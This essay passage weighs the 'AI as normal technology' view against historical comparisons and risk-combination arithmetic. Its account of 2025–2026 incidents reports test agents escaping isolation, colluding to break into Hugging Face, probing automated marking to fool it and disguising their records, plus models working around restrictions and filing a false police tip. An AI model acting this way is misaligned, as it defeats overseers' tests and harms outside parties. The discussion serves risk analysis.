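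Manheim speculates that the period in which a new technology does more harm than good is getting shorter, from some 10,000 years for farming to about 100 for industry and perhaps one terrible year for AI. This trend is little more than a guess, since it rests on only two past cases. Manheim is more confident that there will be a bad period, and gives two-to-one odds that, even if advanced AI turns out fairly well by 2040, people will widely agree it did more harm than good for a while.

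Modern institutions sometimes respond faster than those of 1800, as the Montreal Protocol showed, but Australia did not restrict children's use of social media until more than twenty years after Facebook opened. Manheim also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality, worse working conditions and concentrated power if people manage it badly.

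A forum essay, *"Cotton Gin" AI Risk*, adds the economic argument that AI could make life worse by taking over unpleasant work, as the cotton gin did, and that people who hope for this automation seldom consider that possibility. Suppose a product takes an hour of cleaning and an hour of picking, and a machine cuts the cleaning to six minutes. If the lower price doubles sales, the total work rises from 2 hours to 2.2, nearly all of it picking. The essay also repeats the story that Eli Whitney wanted to reduce slave labour, which his letter does not support, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

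AI could increase demand for the work it leaves to people, as the cotton gin did. Whether that is bad depends on who does the work and whether they can refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more jobs in specifying tasks and supervising AI systems, and these could be good jobs. The cotton gin is therefore a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes from AI, but only a weak reason to expect a bad one.

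### Where the comparison may fail

Slow adoption would not make AI an ordinary technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another forum essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to conclude that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group of AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also disputes that adoption will be slow and that people can control advanced AI without first making sure it shares their aims.

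The most important difference is that agents pursue goals and can react to correction. There are partial precedents, since bacteria became resistant to penicillin and the Munich taxi drivers took corners faster once they had better brakes. But bacteria cannot anticipate a new drug, and a drug does not behave better because it is being tested. An agent that can recognise a test may pass it and act differently afterwards, which would weaken the kind of screening that made drugs comparatively safe.

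Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception. These are advantages that doctors never had over bacteria, but nobody has shown that these methods will keep working as models improve.

Another difference is that thousands of agents may be copies of one model and share its faults. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about one agent fails each day, and people can deal with it. If a shared flaw causes all the errors, the average is the same, but all 1,000 agents fail together about once in three years and none fail on other days.

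There are precedents for the harm that can occur when many copies share a flaw. In 1970 southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop, because most of the plants had the same inherited weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and conclude that society should avoid depending on a few AI models. Unlike a maize grower, a developer that finds a flaw in its model can correct every copy it controls at once.

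Adoption may also be too fast for people to notice harms in time. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people use AI less intensively than adoption figures suggest. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or pictures, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now old, and more than a billion people use AI. Slow adoption would also not protect anyone from deliberate attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process of reorganising a company.

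In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is abnormal because its dangers emerge unexpectedly, even to its developers. They point out that programs have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these programs, but they became mainly tools of defence. Early internet worms upset the balance between attack and defence until better software and faster repairs restored it. This is a good answer about people who misuse AI, but it doesn't cover an agent that attacks a computer without being asked.

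### Drugs, released species or reactors

| Past cases | What agents share with them | Where they differ | Serious harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Testing before release, and many uses that people find later | Most agents need no regulator's approval, and a drug cannot react to a test | 3 of 222 withdrawn |
| Species released against weeds | They can act where nobody sent them, and may be hard to recall | Agents need computers, which their owners can switch off | 4 of 512 reduced other plants' populations |
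| Nuclear reactors | Many parts that affect one another | Valves have no goals and do not cooperate | No American meltdown in over 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 |

None of these rates applies directly to AI agents, because nobody knows whether one drug corresponds to one model, one agent or one year of use. The comparisons are more useful for showing which safeguards might fail.

Drugs are the best comparison for AI that only answers questions, because the developer can test it on typical users and can withdraw it unless it has published the files that let anyone run a copy. Agents with internet access are more like species released into a new environment. In *Fragments*, the software developer Martin Fowler (2026) compared this summer's incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

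The history of biological control suggests a more specific worry. Host-range tests suit species with narrow diets, but they were no help with the rosy wolfsnail, which ate almost any snail. Developers build AI agents to do almost anything, so no list of tests can cover everything they might do. Unlike the snails released on Tahiti, however, AI agents depend on people for electricity, so they may be easier to stop.

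Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems will have unforeseen accidents applies when many AI agents work at once. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied it to AI in 2018. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes six kinds of catastrophe by seven features, one of which comes from Perrow. Some harms follow a direct path, as when a person uses AI to help make a biological weapon. Others arise from feedback between parts that each work as intended. For these, Chin recommends studying how the whole system keeps itself within safe limits, as well as checking the parts.

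Chin also classifies harms by whether they come from one agent or several. When several are involved, investigators may be unable to trace the harm to any of them. The scheme sorts risks but includes no accident rates, so it does not test whether Perrow was right about AI. It does distinguish harms caused by failure from harms caused by competence, which Perrow had little need to do when writing about mechanical parts such as valves.

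### What surprised people in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had separately escaped their test environments, and assumed they were trying to steal the answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were instead trying to learn how the automated marking worked so that they could fool it. Some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators studied contained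 entries that disguised what an agent had done.

Others were less surprised. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the findings matched people's predictions on even more levels than he had expected. His view has a good deal of support. Ten months earlier, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) had described systems that follow the letter of their instructions but defeat the purpose, systems that deceive, and accidents that arise when complex systems interact. Warnings about this kind of harm had therefore gone unheeded, but its scale and the cooperation between agents surprised at least Cotra.

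The break-in is hard to reconcile with one part of the normal-technology argument. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in a 2025 guide to their essay that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. These agents did their damage during a test. Defenders of the argument can say that the test worked because it exposed a fault before customers relied on the agents, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

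Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) returned to the subject in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They describe their position as a middle ground between seeing the incidents as failures of computer security and seeing them as failures to give AI the right aims. The two explanations are compatible, because either better isolation or agents that respected the rules would have prevented the incidents.

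Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from earlier, simpler cheating to an AI takeover, and expects that within about six months agents will be able to hide a lasting presence inside an AI company. There is no agreed scale for that distance, so "halfway" is more an expression of alarm than a measurement. The six-month forecast is more useful because it can be proved wrong.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* reported in August that models at both OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of internal tests. In October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described actions by its Claude models on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders,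 and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

Some social effects were harder to foresee than the technical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that "AI psychosis", in which chatbots that flatter and agree with people seem to feed their delusions, surprised most observers. The election manipulation that many had predicted had not appeared by September 2025. That verdict may need revising, since Nieman Lab reported $187 million of spending to promote AI-generated advertisements, some with fabricated scenes, in the American midterm elections of November 2026. They also describe a 2021 forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo as remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. Congress's technology assessors had the same difficulty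 with genetic engineering.

The clearest beneficial surprises came from mathematics and cryptography. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on a proof by an Anthropic model. The proof overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades. One was that the work needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. The proof lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save about 1 per cent of the work even if the method had no overhead, so the benefit for now is theoretical. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces.

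The US National Security Agency supplied unexplained numbers for a widely used cryptographic standard, and some people feared that they concealed a secret way in. Human searchers had been looking for a joke phrase as the source of the numbers. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), a Claude model found that they came from an ordinary random number generator, which makes a secret way in much less likely.

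People had predicted that AI would do mathematics, but some informed forecasters expected it to take longer. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. As with many new uses for drugs, developers hoped for the later discoveries in general terms but could not have named them in advance.

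A handful of events is too few to estimate how often AI agents cause unanticipated harms or benefits. Public reports also favour events that make a good story, because companies have good reason to announce discoveries and the AI Incident Database, the main public collection of harms, draws on news reports.

### How much weight to give history

Suppose a reader of the historical record puts the chance that a technology causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 0.5 per cent. Someone who considers only AI might say 10 per cent. Real estimates can be this high. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill other people than about extinction.

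One way to combine the two numbers is to ask how likely it is that AI belongs with past technologies. If that probability is *w*, then:

combined risk = *w* × 0.5% + (1 − *w*) × 10%

Another way to combine the numbers is to treat them as two advisers' opinions and average the logarithms of their odds, which gives the higher figure less influence.

| Weight on history | Ordinary average | Average of log odds |
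|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.45% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.25% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.05% | 7.5% |

The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one of the two views is right but doesn't know which. With this method, the weight matters much more than the historical rate. If the estimate made without history is 10 per cent and the two views get equal weight, a historical rate of zero would give 5 per cent, and a rate of 1.5 per cent, the upper limit that 200 safe technologies allow, would give 5.75 per cent. Even a perfect survey of past technologies would therefore barely change the answer for anyone who doubts that AI belongs among them. The estimate made without history matters much more. If it were 2 per cent and the historical rate were 0.5 per cent, equal weights would give 1.25 per cent.

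New events can change the weight given to history. Suppose someone who starts with equal weights thinks an incident like the July break-in had a 5 per cent chance of happening by now if AI resembles past technologies, and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The incident reduces the weight on history to 0.14 and raises the combined risk to 8.6 per cent. If it had not happened, the weight would have risen only to 0.58. Mowshowitz's reaction fits this kind of reasoning. Someone who thinks careless security made the break-in equally likely on both views has no reason to change the weight.

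Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such numbers, because judgements of AI risk rest on no past cases or reliable model and can differ by a factor of ten or more. They prefer policies that help whichever view of AI risk is right, such as stronger computer security, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting of incidents. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't settle every decision. They also favour letting developers publish powerful models openly, and acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Anyone deciding whether to allow open publication has to give some weight to each view, even without stating a number.
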